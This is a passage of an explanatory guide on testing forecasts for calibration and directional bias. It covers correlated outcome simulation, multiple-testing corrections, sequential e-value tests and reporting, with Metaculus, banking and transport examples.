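The simulation suggested earlier for very small sets works for any mix of numeric, yes-or-no and unresolved questions. It draws outcomes from the forecasts themselves to show what luck alone would produce. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) calls this consistency resampling and applies it to any measure of miscalibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses it to draw the band within which a calibrated forecaster's curve should stay.

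Metaculus ran a simulation like this in 2023, in reply to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were near chance. The community's Brier score on 64 such questions was 0.207, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Metaculus treated the community's average forecast on each question as the true probability, drew a Yes or a No for each, calculated the score and repeated this many times. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score is not evidence of miscalibration.

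A normal Brier score is not much evidence about direction, because a lopsided record can still produce one, as Dillon's 41 AI questions did. An auditor looking for directional bias should instead record the total deviation in each simulated run. Metaculus also drew every simulated outcome independently, so no surprise could affect many questions at once.

Banks have a way to add such surprises. They forecast what share of their loans will default within a year, and a recession makes many borrowers default together. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (PD is the probability of default), gives each simulated loan two random numbers, one that all the loans share and one of its own. A third number for each series adapts this to forecasting questions:

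1. Draw a number X from a standard normal distribution for the whole set. It represents a general surprise, and a positive X means faster progress than expected.
2. In the same way, draw a number S for each series and a number E for each question.
3. Combine them for each question: Y = √a × X + √b × S + √(1 − a − b) × E. The correlation between two questions' Y values is a + b if they are in the same series and a if they are not.
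4. Convert Y to u = Φ(Y), which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
5. Turn u into an outcome using the question's own forecast. For a numeric question, u is the PIT value. An event with forecast p happens if u is above 1 − p. With several ordered answers, the result is the answer whose interval contains u. For a date question where early counts as faster, the event has happened by the audit if u is above 1 − F(c), and otherwise the question stays unresolved.
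6. Calculate the total deviation exactly as for the real results, with the same midpoints for unresolved questions and results at the end of a scale.
7. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the number of runs with a total at least as far from 0 as the real one, plus one, divided by 10,001.

Adding one counts the real data as one of the runs, so the p-value can never be exactly 0.

The city's passenger forecaster had four numeric questions and two yes-or-no questions, with a total deviation of 1.13. One simulated run for that set uses a = 0.1, b = 0 and a shared draw X of 0.8.

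| Question | E | Y | u | Simulated outcome | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers, service 1 | −0.5 | −0.22 | 0.41 | PIT value 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Passengers, service 2 | 1.2 | 1.39 | 0.92 | PIT value 0.92 | +0.42 |
| Passengers, service 3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | PIT value 0.64 | +0.14 |
| Passengers, service 4 | −1.4 | −1.08 | 0.14 | PIT value 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Tram line opens (60%) | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.70 | Yes, since u is above 0.40 | +0.20 |
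| Ferry route survives (70%) | −0.9 | −0.60 | 0.27 | No, since u is below 0.30 | −0.35 |

The total is −0.04, much closer to 0 than the real total of 1.13, so this run doesn't count toward the p-value. The p-value is about 0.09 if the questions are independent and about 0.15 if the correlation between them is 0.1.

### Reporting the assumed correlation

The auditor has to choose a because results from a single period aren't enough to estimate it, since a shared shock looks the same as a bias. The best solution is to report the p-value for several values of a. The table gives these p-values for the strongest finding in the Metaculus tournament, the average PIT value of 0.27 on the 37 questions outside the benchmarks, with the correlation within a series kept at 0.5. The total is nearly normal with this many questions, so the p-values come from the variance formula for correlated questions.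 A simulation should give almost the same figures.

| Correlation between different series | P-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 |

The tournament's finding stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.13. Tasche considers 0.05 appropriate for German loans and advises against going above 0.24, the highest value in the international rules on bank capital. The finding is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.24. Loans are only a rough guide to questions about AI, so a reader who thinks that papers, computers and share prices had a strong common cause in 2021 and 2022 can reasonably reject the finding.

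Even a small correlation can change the result of a bias test. In an example from *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, a bank forecasts that 1% of 1,000 borrowers will default, and 19 do. If defaults are independent, the probability of 19 or more is 0.7%. With a correlation of 0.05, it is 11.1%.

### Keeping the largest category statistic

The auditor can use the same runs to correct for testing several categories. In each run, the auditor calculates every category's statistic and keeps the largest absolute value. These 10,000 values show how lopsided the most lopsided category tends to be when the forecaster is calibrated. The corrected p-value for a category in the real data is the share of runs in which the largest value is at least as big as the absolute value of that category's statistic.

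The statistics first need a common scale, which comes from dividing each category's statistic by its standard deviation across the runs. Without this scaling, too many of the largest values would come from the benchmarks. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, the usual z has a standard deviation of about 2.0 for the 32 benchmark questions but only 1.4 for a category of ten.

Hemerik explains the general method, which Westfall and Young published in 1993. It usually reshuffles real data instead of simulating it. All the statistics in a run must come from the same set of outcomes. A shared surprise then makes several categories lopsided in the same runs, as it would in reality, instead of giving each one a separate chance to produce a false finding. With four independent categories, the largest statistic exceeds 2.49 in 5% of runs, so the threshold is almost the same as Bonferroni's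 2.50. If the four always moved together, the threshold would be 1.96.

Hemerik's small example tests which of ten features are associated with fuel economy across five car models. There are only 120 ways to reshuffle five cars. The smallest ordinary p-value is 1/60, which the Bonferroni correction raises to 1/6, too large to be significant at the 10% level. The largest-statistic method finds two features significant at that level.

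The method is especially useful when splits overlap. The earlier analysis of the tournament ran nine tests on categories, due dates and types of benchmark, and many questions were in more than one group. Bonferroni divides the significance threshold by nine regardless of this overlap, but the simulation takes account of it. After each finding, the auditor can remove that category and repeat the calculation for the rest, as in Holm's method, which makes the next finding slightly easier. No method can correct for splits that the auditor tried and didn't record.

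### Testing again whenever a question resolves

Questions resolve one at a time, and an auditor may want to rerun the test after each. Every rerun is another chance for a false positive, and the auditor will probably report the first significant result. With enough independent questions, even a calibrated forecaster's z will eventually go beyond 1.96.

In medical trials, testing the data ten times as they accumulate, without adjusting for the repeated tests, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a trial of a reading app that had no effect. After 100 looks at the data, 37.6% of the simulated trials had produced a significant result.

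If the auditor knows in advance when the checks will happen, stricter significance thresholds are enough to control false positives. McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten checks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For a mid-year check and a final one, the auditor could use thresholds of about 0.5% and then 4.8%, as in a design that *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes.

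Waiting until the end to test can also miss a bias that changes direction. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) examines wind forecasts for the German city of Schwerin. The PIT histogram for the whole period looked close to flat, but the forecasts had been biased one way until the end of 2011 and the other way afterwards. A test that allowed continuous checking had found overwhelming evidence against calibration by the time the bias reversed.

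### A running product

The simplest test of this kind starts at 1 and multiplies by a new factor each time a question resolves:

M = product of (1 + c × (2U − 1)),

where U is the question's PIT value and c is a number between −1 and 1 that the auditor fixes in advance. A positive c looks for results above the forecasts, and a negative c looks for results below them. It is a special case of a method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

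M is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, U averages 0.5 whatever has happened so far, so 2U − 1 averages 0 and each factor averages 1. The gambler then can't expect to gain. M can't fall below 0, because 2U − 1 is between −1 and 1.

If the gambler stops as soon as M reaches 20, or when the questions run out, the average of M at stopping is still 1 because the bets are fair. If M reaches 20 with probability q, that average is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore check after every question and report a bias at the 5% level if M ever reaches 20.

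Here is the product for five invented PIT values with c = 0.5.

| PIT value | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.51 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.19 |
| 0.80 | 1.30 | 2.85 |

The mean test on these five values gives a z of 1.9 and a p-value of 0.05, but the product is far below the 20 needed to signal a bias. With c = 0.5, no factor can exceed 1.5, so reaching 20 takes at least eight questions. A c of 1 would allow an earlier signal, but a single PIT value of 0 would then make the product 0 permanently, and the Metaculus record has five such values.

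For a yes-or-no question, the auditor uses o − p in place of 2U − 1. To test for bias in either direction, the auditor can average two products, one with c and one with −c, and report a bias only once the average reaches 20.

Being able to check at any time reduces power. If every forecast is half a standard deviation too low, M with c = 0.5 reaches 20 within 34 independent questions about 60% of the time, while a single planned mean test would detect the bias 80% of the time. Part of the loss comes from the threshold, which is set high enough to allow checking forever. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold can be lower if the auditor commits to a maximum number of questions. The auditor can find this lower threshold by simulation, recording the highest value M reaches in each run and taking the value that only 5% of runs exceed.

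Arnold and colleagues use a more flexible version that estimates the shape of the miscalibration from earlier PIT values, so it can also detect forecasts that are too narrow. It places no bets on the first ten values, which leaves only 20 to bet on in a set of 30.

### Overlapping questions

The running product relies on U averaging 0.5 given all the results already in the product. This holds if each forecast came after the earlier results, or if those results carry no information about the new question. It fails for two forecasts made on the same day about the same record on successive dates, because the first result helps predict the second, so the second U need not average 0.5 given the first result.

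For forecasts issued every month about a date h months ahead, Arnold and colleagues split the sequence into h parts whose forecasts don't overlap and calculate a product for each. The auditor averages the highest value each product has reached, and the threshold rises by a factor of e × ln(h), from 20 to about 135 for forecasts 12 months ahead. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* applies this method to several countries and finds that models failed in particular episodes, such as the financial crisis in the United States. Tests over the full period often missed these failures.

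For a mixed set, it is simpler to average the PIT values of all the questions that were open together and use that average as a single U. Its expected value is still 0.5 for a calibrated forecaster, however strongly the questions are related. Nearly all the tournament's questions were open together, so its 37 questions outside the benchmarks would give a single factor, which is 1.23 with c = −0.5. That is very little evidence of bias, which shows how much the smaller p-values for the same questions depend on the assumed correlation.

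### Checking a finding on new questions

Before new questions open, the auditor should write down the category, the direction of bias and the test. The plan should allow for a smaller bias than the first audit found, since statistically significant estimates from small sets tend to be exaggerated.

Adding new questions to the old ones and repeating the ordinary test is not a valid check. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a scientist tosses a coin 280 times, needs 154 heads to call it unfair and falls short. The scientist can't toss more and repeat the ordinary test, because the first test already used the whole 5% allowance for false positives. If the scientist had used a running product from the start, the new tosses could continue it. Every batch must then count, including any that lower the product, and the size of the bets on each batch must be fixed before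 its results arrive.

With several separate periods, the auditor no longer has to assume a correlation within each one. Each period's average counts as one observation, and the spread between periods gives the standard error. This method needs a fairly long record. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* simulated five years of loans with a forecast default rate of 2%. A test at the 1% level wrongly rejected correct forecasts about 2% of the time, and when the true rate was 2.5%, it detected the error only 20% of the time.

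### A model report

In this invented audit, treating the 36 questions as independent would have given a p-value of 0.02 and a false impression of strong evidence.

The transport forecaster's 36 numeric questions, in 12 series of three, had an average PIT value of 0.61 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.79, p = 0.23), where 0.5 means no bias. The interval and p-value assume a correlation of 0.5 within series and 0.05 between them. The p-value would be 0.11 with no correlation between series and 0.32 with a correlation of 0.1. We chose the main test before seeing the results and ran five tests in all: one pooled, one of differences and three on categories. After correction, the smallest p-value among the category tests was 0.25. The audit could reliably detect only a shift of about one standard deviation or more, so it can't rule out a smaller bias.
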